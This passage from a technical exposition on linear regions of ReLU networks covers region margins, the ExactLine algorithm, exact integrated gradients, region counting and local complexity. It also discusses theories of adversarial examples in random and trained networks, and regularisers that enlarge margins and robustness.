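The margin also gives the distance to the boundary only in the worst direction. From (2, 1), a step in the direction (2, 1) runs parallel to the long sides of the region and stays inside it for a distance of 4.47, ten times the margin. A particular change δ can be checked by comparing the activation patterns at x and x + δ, which requires no gradients. The region is convex, so if the patterns match, every point between x and x + δ has the same pattern and the local map is exact along the whole segment. Lee and colleagues combine this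 test with a binary search to find how far a region extends in a chosen direction.

### Boundaries that change nothing

The local map can stay the same when the activation pattern changes. Moving from (2, 1) in the direction (2, 1), the input leaves its region at (6, 3), where unit 4 switches on. But unit 3 has a value of 2 there and is still the maximum in their pooling window, so the output remains 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.5. The map changes only at (10, 5), where unit 4 reaches the same value as unit 3. The local map is therefore exact for a distance of 8.94 in this direction, twice the distance to the region's boundary.

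A unit that loses the max-pool can also make the margin misleadingly small. At (1.05, 0), unit 1 has a value of 0.05 and is 0.035 away from switching off. But unit 2 has a value of 2.1, so unit 1 doesn't affect the output whether it is on or off. The nearest boundary that changes the local map is where unit 3 switches off, 0.425 away, or about 12 times as far.

When max-pooling directly follows a ReLU layer, we can avoid this problem by leaving out the ReLU boundaries of losing units. If the winner is on, the window's contribution to the local map stays the same as long as the winner stays on and ahead of the others. If every unit in the window is off, the contribution stays the same until one of them switches on. Ties between units that are both off do not affect the map, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, skip them to save computation.

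In a deeper network, a unit's boundary also has no effect if every path from that unit to the output passes through a unit that is off. Kinks can cancel too, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. So the margin calculated from the activation pattern is only a lower bound on how far the local map stays exact.

### Measured margins

Lee and colleagues measured margins in two trained networks, each with 98% accuracy. One classifies MNIST digits and has four hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each. The other identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and it has 512 hidden units and uses leaky ReLUs. The table gives the margins on test data. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, and the vowel data is in its original units.

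| Network and norm | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 |
| MNIST, l1 | 0.0022 | 0.0053 | 0.0106 | 0.0866 |
| Vowels, l2 | 0.000023 | 0.000061 | 0.000113 | 0.000438 |
| Vowels, l1 | 0.000066 | 0.000177 | 0.000337 | 0.001322 |

The MNIST margins are much smaller than the changes that matter in practice. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or 0.0039, which is more than six times the median l2 margin. Changing a single pixel by one level may still stay inside the region, because the l2 margin is the distance to the boundary in the worst direction. The l1 margin is more informative about single pixels. In the median image it is 0.0053, so changing the most sensitive pixel by about 1.4 grey levels is enough to switch a unit.

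Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level in each of the 784 pixels moves the input about 0.0039 towards or away from the nearest boundary, more than six times the median l2 margin. The noise's typical total length is 28 × 0.0039 = 0.11, about 180 times the median margin, but most of that length runs parallel to any given boundary. The noise could also move the input across the boundaries of the network's other 1,199 hidden units.

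No two of the 10,000 MNIST test images shared a linear region, so the local map calculated for one was never the local map of another.

The recurrent network's margins are in different units from the MNIST margins, so we cannot compare their sizes directly. The recurrent network applies the same 512 neurons at each of 7 to 29 time steps, and each step adds more boundaries.

The margin measures only how far the input can move with the gradient guaranteed to stay the same, so a small margin does not mean that the classifier's decision is fragile. At (2, 1) in the example, a step of 0.447 can change the gradient, but changing the decision takes a step of at least 0.837.

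Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on photographs with about 270,000 input numbers each. They replaced the network's max-pooling with average pooling to reduce the number of inequalities. They did not compute its margins, because this would have been too demanding without a cluster of GPUs, so their measurements do not show how large the margins are in image classifiers of that size.

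### Following a straight line through the regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm divides the straight line between two inputs into pieces on which the network is affine, working one layer at a time. In the example, t runs from 0 to 1 along the line from (0.5, 0) to (2.5, 2).

An affine layer maps a line segment to a line segment or a single point, so ExactLine only needs to compute the two ends. The sums of units 1 to 4 are −0.5, 1, 1.5 and −3 at the start, and 3.5, 3, 3.5 and −1 at the end.

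At the ReLU layer, each sum changes at a constant rate along the segment and crosses zero at most once. The crossing point is

t = z_start / (z_start − z_end).

Only unit 1 changes sign, at t = 0.5/4 = 0.125, and ExactLine cuts the line there.

At the max-pooling layer, the algorithm takes each piece and each window in turn. It finds the unit with the largest value at the start of the piece and calculates where each of the other units would overtake it. It cuts the line at the earliest of these points, then repeats the calculation with the new largest unit until no unit overtakes before the end of the piece. On the piece from t = 0.125 to t = 1, unit 1 starts 1.25 below unit 2 and ends 0.5 above it, so it overtakes 1.25/1.75 of the way along, at t = 0.75.

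Affine maps preserve proportions along a line, so ExactLine can convert each cut back into an input. Here the cuts are at (0.75, 0.25) and (2, 1.5). The gradient stays the same at the first cut because unit 1's output is smaller than unit 2's, so max-pooling discards it. At the second cut, the gradient changes from (5, −4) to (3, 0). In a deeper network, ExactLine would pass all three pieces to the next layer and cut them further.

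With the pieces known, integrated gradients no longer needs sampling. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the exact attribution is the sum over the pieces of gradient times distance moved. On this line it is

- 2 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3) = 9 for x₁
- 2 × (0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 0) = −6 for x₂

These add up to 3, the rise in output from 1 to 4. Sampling the gradient at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give 9.2 and −6.4 instead.

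Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact integrated gradients for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using a black image as the baseline. They compared the results with the usual sampling method, which takes enough samples for the attributions to add up to approximately the change in output. They also counted the samples needed to bring the error below 5%, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. The table gives averages.

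| Network | Gradients for the exact result | Error of the usual method | Samples for 5% error | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The exact method computes one gradient per piece, so the first column of numbers is also the number of pieces on the line from a black image to the original. A pure white pixel rises by 255 grey levels along that line. Across the average piece, it changes by about a tenth of a grey level in the small network and by less than a fiftieth in the large one. These networks had no max-pooling, which would have added more boundaries between pieces.

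Errors of 25% to 45% can pass the usual check because errors in different pixels can cancel when the attributions are added up. The last column uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each sampling interval instead of using only the gradient at the start. It needed fewer samples on average, though it was less accurate for some images in every network.

Sampling can also miss whole pieces of a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions by varying the distance to an approaching aircraft. Using ExactLine, they found a range of distances where the network advised a strong left turn, with weak left turns advised on either side of that range. The strong turn did not appear when they sampled the same line.

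ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mostly because of their very large max-pooling layers.

### How many regions there are

The number of pieces along a line has a simple upper limit, which Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove for fully connected networks. Each ReLU can cut a piece at most once, so a layer of n units turns one piece into at most n + 1. With layers of n₁, …, n_L units, the line has at most

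(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

pieces. For the MNIST network with four layers of 300 units, this is 301⁴, or about 8 billion. Real networks come nowhere near such limits. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Hanin and Rolnick that, with the usual random starting weights, the average number of pieces grows roughly in proportion to the total number of units, which here is 1,200.

Hanin and Rolnick also studied the number of regions in the whole input space. According to the summary in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025), the expected number for random weights is at most the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, under reasonable conditions on how the weights are drawn. For 100 units and two inputs, this gives 10,000, far below the 2 million or more that specially chosen weights can produce. The bound is of little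 use when there are many inputs. For the MNIST network, it is 1,200⁷⁸⁴, far more than the 2¹²⁰⁰ possible activation patterns.

The regions can be counted exactly when the input has few dimensions. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lists every region inside a bounded part of the input space. The method uses linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities, to find which first-layer hyperplanes cross that part of the space. It then starts in one region, crosses each side into neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones. Within each of these regions, it repeats the search for the next layer.

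For each region, AffineLens also finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. The radius of that ball is the largest margin any input in the region can have. In the example, the radius for the region containing (2, 1) is 0.671, which is half the distance between the region's long sides.

Counting every region takes far more computation as the input dimension grows. One layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 19 trillion with ten. Listing every region of a network that takes whole photographs is therefore infeasible.

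Patel and Montúfar measure the density of boundaries near the data instead, which they call local complexity. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the biases, so that each boundary moves around slightly, and calculate the expected amount of boundary per unit volume at each input. Averaging over the data gives the local complexity. For one unit with weighted sum z, the contribution at an input is approximately

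‖∇z‖₂ × φ(z),

where φ is the bell-shaped density of the noise. A unit with no active path to the output contributes nothing. For ReLU(x − 1) with σ = 0.5, the density is 0.48 at x = 1.5 and 0.0003 at x = 3, far from the kink. The same conditions, a sum near zero and a large gradient, also make the region margin small. But the margin depends only on the nearest boundary, while local complexity adds up the contributions of all the units.

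Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images, using starting weights twice as large as usual. Late in training, the local complexity fell and the network became harder to fool with adversarial changes. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues had reported a similar drop in the number of regions near the data. Local complexity is an average over many inputs, so a fall does not guarantee a larger margin at any particular one. In other settings, Patel and Montúfar found less regular behaviour.

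Fewer regions can also be a sign that training has failed. Qi and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on randomly labelled points and counted the regions exactly. Adding more points made the task harder and sharply reduced the number of regions. In the hardest cases, the networks also failed to form useful decision boundaries. A local map that stays exact over a large region may therefore belong to a network that has not learned its task.

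## Whether the linear approximation holds across many regions

The MNIST network that Lee and colleagues measured had a median region margin of 0.0006, so almost any change worth studying takes an image out of its linear region. The local affine map is no longer exact beyond the boundary, but it may still be a good approximation. Its accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes along the way, which the number of boundaries crossed does not reliably indicate.

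### Many kinks, small error

A network can add 999 small ReLUs to f(x) = x, with kinks at 0.001, 0.002, …, 0.999 and output weights of either 0.001 or −0.001. At x = 0 the slope is 1, so the local linear map predicts an output of 1 at x = 1. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 crosses 999 region boundaries.

If all the weights are positive, every kink steepens the function. The slope climbs to 1.999 and the true output at x = 1 is 1.4995, so the linear prediction is a third too low. If the weights alternate in sign, each kink cancels the previous change in slope, so the slope stays between 1 and 1.001 and the true output is 1.0005. Random signs give a result in between, with the final slope typically about 0.03 away from 1.

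The same reasoning works with many inputs. For a change u, the true change in output is the average of ∇f(x + tu)·u as t goes from 0 to 1, while the local map predicts ∇f(x)·u. The error is therefore the average of (∇f(x + tu) − ∇f(x))·u. This gives the bound that Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, take as their starting point:

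|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u| ≤ ‖u‖ × max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖.

In the example network, the estimated step from (2, 1) to the decision boundary has length 0.703. Within that distance the gradient can change only from (5, −4) to (3, 0), a change of length 4.47, so the error is at most 4.47 × 0.703 = 3.14. The actual error is 0.854, mainly because the gradient stays constant for the first 70% of the step.

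The gradient at x can be used to predict whether a step will change the decision only if the gradient changes by much less than its own length over a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Here it changes by 70% of its length, so the network is not close to linear over that distance, even though the step crosses just one boundary between linear regions.

### Tracing the gradient change to individual layers

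In a ReLU network, the gradient can change only because some masks D change. Bartlett and colleagues separate the effects of the layers by switching the masks from one input's pattern to the other's, one layer at a time. For two hidden layers, write D₁ and D₂ for the masks at x, and D₁′ and D₂′ for the masks at y. Adding and subtracting W₃D₂W₂D₁′W₁ gives

∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = W₃D₂W₂(D₁ − D₁′)W₁ + W₃(D₂ − D₂′)W₂D₁′W₁.

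A deeper network has one such term for every hidden layer j:

[W_L D_{L−1}(x) … W_{j+1}] (D_j(x) − D_j(y)) [W_j D_{j−1}(y) … W₁].

The middle factor is nonzero only at units that flip, meaning they are on at one input and off at the other. The right-hand factor contains the gradients of layer j's weighted sums at y, and the left-hand factor gives the effect of the flipped units on the output. A layer therefore contributes little if few of its units flip, if the flipped units have little influence on the output, or if their effects cancel. For a network with max-pooling, S_jD_j replaces D_j.

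The formula depends only on the two endpoints, so it does not reflect a unit that switches off and then on again between them, although that unit may have affected the output in between. The error bound therefore uses the largest gradient change anywhere within the distance ‖u‖.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that such examples exist because networks are too linear. Their argument has a mathematical premise about linear functions and an empirical premise about networks.

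The mathematical premise is that a linear function of many inputs is easy to push across zero. Suppose f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction. The squared cosines of the angles between x and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the squared cosine between x and w is 1/d on average. The output is therefore typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. A step straight along the gradient changes it by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so a step of about

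‖x‖/√d

is enough to change its sign. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, that is 3.6% of the image's length. For a photograph with 150,528 input numbers, it is 0.26%.

The empirical premise is that a trained network stays close to linear over a step of this size. If both premises hold, the gradient at the original image points towards an adversarial example, and a single step reaches it.

A single gradient step often changes a network's decision, but this doesn't show that the linear approximation holds along the step, because the output only has to cross zero. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) report in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that Goodfellow and his co-authors took the success of the fast gradient sign method as experimental support for their explanation. In the example network, one step of 0.167 along the gradient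 from (1, 1.05) changes the decision, but the gradient jumps from (3, 0) to (5, −4) during the step, a change larger than the original gradient. The step succeeded because the function became steeper, so the failure of linearity helped the attack.

Bubeck and colleagues recount that Goodfellow's team trained networks on adversarial examples and made them somewhat resistant to one-step attacks. Madry and colleagues later found that attacks that recompute the gradient at every step still fooled these networks. There were adversarial examples near the starting image, but the gradient at that image was not accurate enough to find them, so near-linearity cannot explain why they exist.

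### What holds for random weights

Both premises can be proved for networks with random weights. The theorems below concern ReLU networks with no biases and a single output, whose sign is the decision. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers, except that Bubeck and colleagues choose each output weight at random from +1 and −1. Each result holds with high probability over the weights, for an input chosen before the weights.

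The mathematical premise carries over to random networks of fixed depth because of a symmetry in their weights. Reversing the signs of all the weights into a unit switches it between on and off, and the reversed weights are just as likely as the originals. Bartlett and colleagues use this symmetry to show that the gradient at x has the same distribution as if fair coin tosses had decided which units were on, so its direction is uniformly random. Since positive homogeneity gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, the output typically has magnitude about ‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, just as for a random linear function.

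Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that adversarial examples exist in networks where each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. They used gradient flow, which moves the input continuously and updates the gradient at every point, and showed that a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output.

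Daniely and Schacham's proof needs the gradient's length to stay above a fixed bound, but the gradient need not stay nearly constant. Suppose the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, and consider points within about √(ln d) of it. The vector of weighted sums in each layer can then move by a distance of order √(ln d). Turning off a unit that was clearly on adds at least a fixed amount to the square of this distance, so at most order ln d such units can turn off. Most of the active units therefore stay on, and Daniely and Schacham show that any large enough set of them keeps the gradient above the required length. The output must then fall steadily along the path, however much the path bends. Near-linearity is therefore sufficient for adversarial examples of this size but not necessary.

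Bubeck and colleagues did prove near-linearity, for networks with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_i ReLU(w_i·x), where each a_i is +1 or −1 at random.

One gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign. For ReLUs, k must exceed the input dimension d by a factor of order log² d but must not grow exponentially with d.

A random network can stay nearly linear across many kinks because the changes in its gradient mostly cancel. Suppose it has d = 10,000 inputs and k = 1,000,000 units, and scale the input to length 100. A step of length 1 at right angles to the input, in a direction chosen without looking at the weights, turns the input by 0.01 radians. Each unit switches with probability equal to this angle divided by π, so the step switches about 3,200 units and crosses as many region boundaries. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length about 0.001. These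 vectors have random directions and signs, so their sum has length about 0.06, compared with 3.2 if they all pointed the same way. The gradient has length 0.71, so it changes by about 8%.

An attacker can choose a direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover all directions at once. Bubeck and colleagues do this by checking a fine grid of points around the input and then bounding how much the gradient can change between them. The gradient can still jump between neighbouring grid points, because a ReLU network is not smooth at very small scales. But fewer than 4d units can switch there, and even if their effects add up, they change the gradient by only about √(d/k), up to a logarithmic factor. This change is small when k is much larger than d, which is why the proof needs the width condition.

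When ‖x‖ = √d, how close the function is to linear depends on the distance moved from x. Over distances much less than 1, individual kinks matter. Over longer distances that are still much less than √d, their effects average out and the function is nearly linear. At distances comparable to √d, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and the function may be complicated. The adversarial step has length of order 1, which puts it in the nearly linear range.

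A single direction, the sum of all the vectors a_i w_i, even works for most inputs. About half the units are on at any given input, so the gradient there is the sum of a random half of these vectors and makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the full sum.

Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers, looking for the smallest step along the gradient that changes the sign of the output. They used 100 networks with 100 inputs each. With one hidden layer, the search succeeded for every input once d and k exceeded 50, and the smallest step did not depend noticeably on either. Deeper networks needed larger d and k for the search to succeed on every input. The search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, a length of about 14. An input with 50 coordinates has a length of about 7, so at the smallest sizes, a step that changes the sign within this limit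 may not be small relative to the input.

### Narrow layers and great depth

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The layers can differ in width, provided that the narrowest is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The extension also covers widths close to d, which the theorem for one hidden layer leaves out. The step needed is again of order ‖x‖/√d, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

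The narrowest layer limits how far the near-linearity extends. Suppose an input of length 100 with 10,000 coordinates feeds a layer of 100 units, whose weighted sums have length about 10. A step of length 1 moves these sums by about 0.1 in a random direction, but by about 1 in the worst direction. A 1% change in the input can therefore become a 10% change in what later layers receive. Making the later layers wider does not help, because the original and changed signals grow together. Up to logarithmic factors, the gradient stays nearly constant within a distance of √m instead of √d, where m is the smallest width and d is the number of input coordinates.

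Narrow layers also make part of the proof easier, because all the inputs near x reach later layers through only m numbers, and a grid over their possible values needs far fewer points. Bartlett and colleagues divide the network at its bottlenecks and bound each layer's term in the gradient decomposition separately. If a layer is not much wider than the bottleneck before it, only a small fraction of its units flip, as in Daniely and Schacham's argument. If it is much wider, many units may flip, but their effects largely cancel, as in a network with one wide hidden layer.

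The proof requires layers far wider than any used in practice. Its condition includes the logarithm of the largest width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and the unspecified constant set to 1, a largest width of a million would require a smallest width with more than 270 digits. The experiments with random networks suggest that much smaller networks behave similarly, but the theorem does not cover them.

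Great depth removes the adversarial examples altogether. A random ReLU layer turns two inputs that are an angle θ apart into outputs whose angle has the cosine

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ,

on average. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. Opposite inputs become perpendicular after one layer and then follow the same path. With enough layers, all inputs point in nearly the same direction.

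Bartlett and colleagues study networks with very wide layers and at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension. For d = 100, this means at least a million layers. They prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the output is almost the same for every input of length 1. Changing the input's direction then cannot change the output's sign, but the network is also useless as a classifier. Bartlett and colleagues do not know how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and d³ layers, or what happens when the width grows exponentially with d.

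### Trained networks

The cancellation in random networks depends on the weights being independent. Training adjusts all the weights together and could arrange them so that the changes reinforce one another, as in the 999-kink function with only positive weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, as they are with random starting weights.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the assumption of linearity behind Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples. They used ExactLine, which finds every boundary between linear regions along a line, to examine several trained networks around test images, and they rejected the assumption.

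Their integrated-gradients measurements on CIFAR-10 show that the gradient changes considerably over long distances. If it were nearly constant between a black image and a photograph, a single gradient sample would give accurate attributions, but the usual method needed well over a hundred on average. However, the distance between the two images equals the photograph's norm. The theorems would allow complicated behaviour at that distance even in a random network, so these measurements are little evidence about the much shorter steps of an attack.

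Daniely and Schacham measured the size of adversarial changes in networks trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. The networks had depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The images were scaled to length 28, so ‖x‖/√d is 1. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, which is the order of magnitude the theorems give for random weights. But gradient descent recomputes the gradient at each step, so its success does not show that the networks were nearly linear.

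These findings are compatible because the theorems show near-linearity and adversarial examples in networks with random weights and suitable widths, while the ExactLine tests concern particular trained networks. A trained network can have adversarial examples at a similar distance without being nearly linear, because the gradient's norm only has to stay large enough. If a step crosses many regions, the network is not exactly linear along it, but a random network can stay close to linear even when the step crosses thousands of boundaries. Only a large change in the gradient, or a large error in the output predicted by the linear approximation, is evidence against approximate linearity.

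Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, were much closer to linear in practice, and suggested that this may contribute to their robustness. This result, too, does not fit the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier is not necessarily vulnerable, because a linear function with a short gradient has a distant decision boundary. In Goodfellow's argument, the vulnerability comes from a long gradient, and linearity makes the vulnerability easy to exploit.

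### Gradient maps that change when the output does not

A gradient can change a great deal while the output hardly changes. At (1.8, 1.4) in the example network, units 1 and 2 tie and the output is 1.9. Gradient × input assigns 9 to x₁ and −5.6 to x₂ on one side of the boundary, but 5.4 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ on the other, so an arbitrarily small step across the boundary can change the attribution to x₂ from −5.6 to 0.

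Image classifiers show the same effect on a larger scale. Armenta credits Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues with showing in 2019 that small changes to an image substantially altered maps made with gradient × input and with integrated gradients, while barely affecting the output. By his account, they traced the effect to the boundaries between linear regions. Saliency maps for two nearly identical images may therefore differ even when the scores are almost the same.

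Two functions can have nearly equal outputs everywhere while their local linear maps differ by any amount. Adding the ripple 0.01 sin(10,000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 100. Armenta proves that, at any nonzero input, two ReLU networks with the same architecture can have knowledge matrices that differ by any chosen amount, even when their outputs are within any chosen tolerance of each other everywhere. Fitting a network to correct output values therefore does not, by itself, control its gradients.

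### How much of the change reaches the logits

Armenta measures this effect with the knowledge matrix M(x) = [J diag(x) | c], whose rows add up to the logits. Between two images, the rows of the change in M add up to the changes in the logits. He splits the change in M into a visible part, which spreads each logit's change evenly over its row, and an invisible part, whose rows add up to zero. He then defines the coherence of the change as

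A = (length of the logit change)² / (length of the matrix change)²,

where the length of a matrix is its Frobenius norm. A small coherence means that the contributions to the logits changed far more than the logits themselves.

Moving from (2, 1) to (2, 2) in the example changes the row of M from (10, −4 | −1.5) to (6, 0 | −3.5). The entries change by −4, 4 and −2, which add up to the output change of −2. The coherence is 4/36, or 0.11.

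Armenta also separates the change inside regions from the change at their boundaries. The change inside regions is the average gradient along the line times the step, which is also the integrated-gradients attribution. Here the average gradient is (4, −2), so this change is (0, −2 | 0) and accounts for the whole fall in output. The boundary at (2, 1.5) contributes the rest, (−4, 6 | −2), which sums to zero because the output is continuous. Crossing the boundary therefore only redistributes the contributions, but the new gradient affects how the output changes afterwards. The gradient at (2, 1) alone would have predicted a fall of 4, twice the true amount.

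Armenta applied six attacks to ImageNet classifiers and compared each original image with its attacked version. Three of the attacks, DeepFool, CW and Square, stop near the decision boundary. FGSM takes a single gradient sign step, while PGD and APGD take many steps and go well past the boundary. The table gives median coherence, based on 110 to 200 image pairs per entry. The first column of numbers gives the range over ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet.

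| Attack | Three deep networks | ResNet-18 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.010–0.016 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.099 |
| Square | 0.015–0.027 | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| CW | 0.024–0.037 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| FGSM | 0.030–0.061 | 0.093 | 0.191 | 0.453 |
| APGD | 0.113–0.228 | 0.229 | 0.837 | 1.28 |
| PGD | 0.100–0.216 | 0.338 | 1.25 | 1.72 |

No median exceeds 0.23 in the three deep networks. The higher values for VGG and AlexNet may reflect the attack settings rather than the architectures, because the attacks used their default settings only on those two networks.

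Armenta uses a coherence of 1 as a reference because any single-pixel change within one region has that value. But coherence can be below 1 even when the gradient has not changed. In the example, a step of (0.1, 0.1) from (2, 1) stays inside the region, so the local map predicts the output exactly. The contributions change by 0.5 and −0.4, so the output rises by 0.1 and the coherence is 0.024. This is lower than the 0.11 for the step to (2, 2), where the linear prediction was wrong by a factor of two. A step of (0.1, −0.1), whose contributions reinforce each other, has a coherence of 1.98.

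The result also depends on the pixel values, because a change in the gradient is scaled by the whole value of each pixel, while the linear effect of the attack is scaled only by the change in the pixel. If an attack changes a pixel by 1% and its derivative by 10%, the change in the derivative affects the matrix ten times as much as the change in the pixel. The medians therefore show that attacks rearrange the contributions far more than they move the logits, but they do not measure the error of the linear approximation.

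The attacks rank in a similar order on all six networks, and Armenta attributes this to how far each attack pushes the input past the decision boundary. In these samples, ranking the attacks by the size of the logit change alone gives an even more consistent order. On larger samples from the three deep networks, however, ranking by coherence is more consistent.

He also conjectures that crossing more boundaries lowers coherence. In a pilot study on VGG, pairs of images whose activation patterns differed more did have lower coherence when he held the size of the logit change fixed, with rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.34 for the three attacks he tested. He does not consider the mechanism established, because he had to use the logit change as a stand-in for the size of the attack, and larger attacks could produce the same pattern.

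The large changes in the matrix have not yet made it more useful for detecting or constructing altered images. Hidden activations worked better than the matrix in most of his detectors, and on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 they gave better detection for all 16 attacks he tried. He also used the matrix to search for changes to an image that would alter the classifier's decision, but found none in 54 trials on the three deep networks.

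## Training networks to be more nearly linear

Adding a term to the training loss can keep a network nearly linear around its inputs, which ordinary training does not do. Researchers have added such terms to make gradients more stable and to make classifiers harder to attack. These aims differ, because a stable gradient is not necessarily small, or vice versa.

A guarantee that the output barely changes requires both the change predicted by the gradient and the error of that prediction to be small for every δ in the perturbation set. This set usually contains all changes with an l∞ norm of at most some radius ε. The function 100x has the same gradient everywhere, so the prediction is exact, but a step of 0.1 still changes the output by 10. For ReLU(100(x − 0.05)), the gradient at x = 0 is zero and predicts no change, but a step of 0.1 from there raises the output from 0 to 5.

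### Pushing region boundaries away

Lee and colleagues aim only for stability, so they accept a gradient of any size. Their first idea was to train the network to maximise the region margin, which is the smallest |z|/‖∇z‖₂ over the hidden units. This is hard to optimise because the margin depends only on the unit with the smallest ratio, and the ratio can grow without limit as ∇z shrinks.

They therefore borrow a device from support vector machines, which place a linear boundary as far as possible from the data. If |z| is at least 1, the distance to a unit's boundary is at least 1/‖∇z‖₂, so shortening the gradient guarantees a larger distance. Replacing the strict requirement on |z| with a penalty gives each unit the cost

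‖∇z‖₂² + C max(0, 1 − |z|).

The second term, called a hinge, is zero once |z| reaches 1. In the example network at (2, 1), unit 3 has z = 2 and gradient (−1, 2), so its penalty is 5. Halving its weights and bias lowers the penalty to 1.25 but leaves its boundary 0.894 from the point. If C is above 2.5, shrinking the unit further raises the penalty, which can then fall only if the boundary moves away from the point.

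Lee and colleagues average this loss over all the hidden units. The squared gradient length is a sum over input coordinates, so they can estimate it from a random sample of coordinates. On MNIST, a training step that sampled 3 of the 784 pixels took 2.3 times as long as an ordinary step, and a step that used all the pixels took 21 times as long. The table gives results for the full method.

| Training on MNIST | Accuracy | Median l2 margin | Median l1 margin | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
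|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| Regularised, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| Regularised, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

The median l2 margin grew about 15-fold at the same accuracy and 50-fold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. Even the larger margin is a tenth of the l2 limit of 0.3 that is common for attacks on MNIST classifiers.

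The benefit was much smaller on photographs. Lee and colleagues tested an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, searching a small l∞ ball around each image for the largest change in the gradient of the correct class. Regularisation reduced the median change by only 6%, while accuracy stayed at about 81%.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, train the network to push both the region boundaries and the decision boundary away from the training points. Let d_B be the distance from an input to the boundary of its linear region, and d_D its distance to the decision boundary according to the local map. If d_D is at most d_B, the nearest point on the decision boundary lies where the map is exact, so d_D is the true distance. Otherwise, the only guarantee is that no change shorter than d_B alters the decision.

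At (2, 1) in the example, d_B is 0.447 and d_D is 0.703, so the guaranteed distance is 0.447. At (1.2, 0.8), d_B is 0.268 and d_D is 0.203, so the decision boundary is exactly 0.203 away.

Their regulariser, MMR, has a target for each distance, here called t_B and t_D:

max(0, 1 − d_B/t_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/t_D).

For a misclassified input, d_D is negative, so the penalty pushes the input towards the correct side. With both targets set to 1, the penalty at (2, 1) is 0.553 + 0.297 = 0.85. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over several of the nearest boundaries of each kind.

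The next table shows their results for small convolutional networks. "Attack succeeds" is the share of test images for which they found a perturbation within the l∞ limit that leads to a wrong decision, and "not proved safe" is the share for which they could not rule one out. Both shares include images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

| Dataset and limit | Training | Clean error | Attack succeeds | Not proved safe |
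|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.9% | 74.0% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 0.8% | 3.0% | 100% |
| | MMR | 1.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| | MMR and adversarial | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 24.6% | 91.0% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 27.0% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| | MMR | 34.6% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| | MMR and adversarial | 35.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

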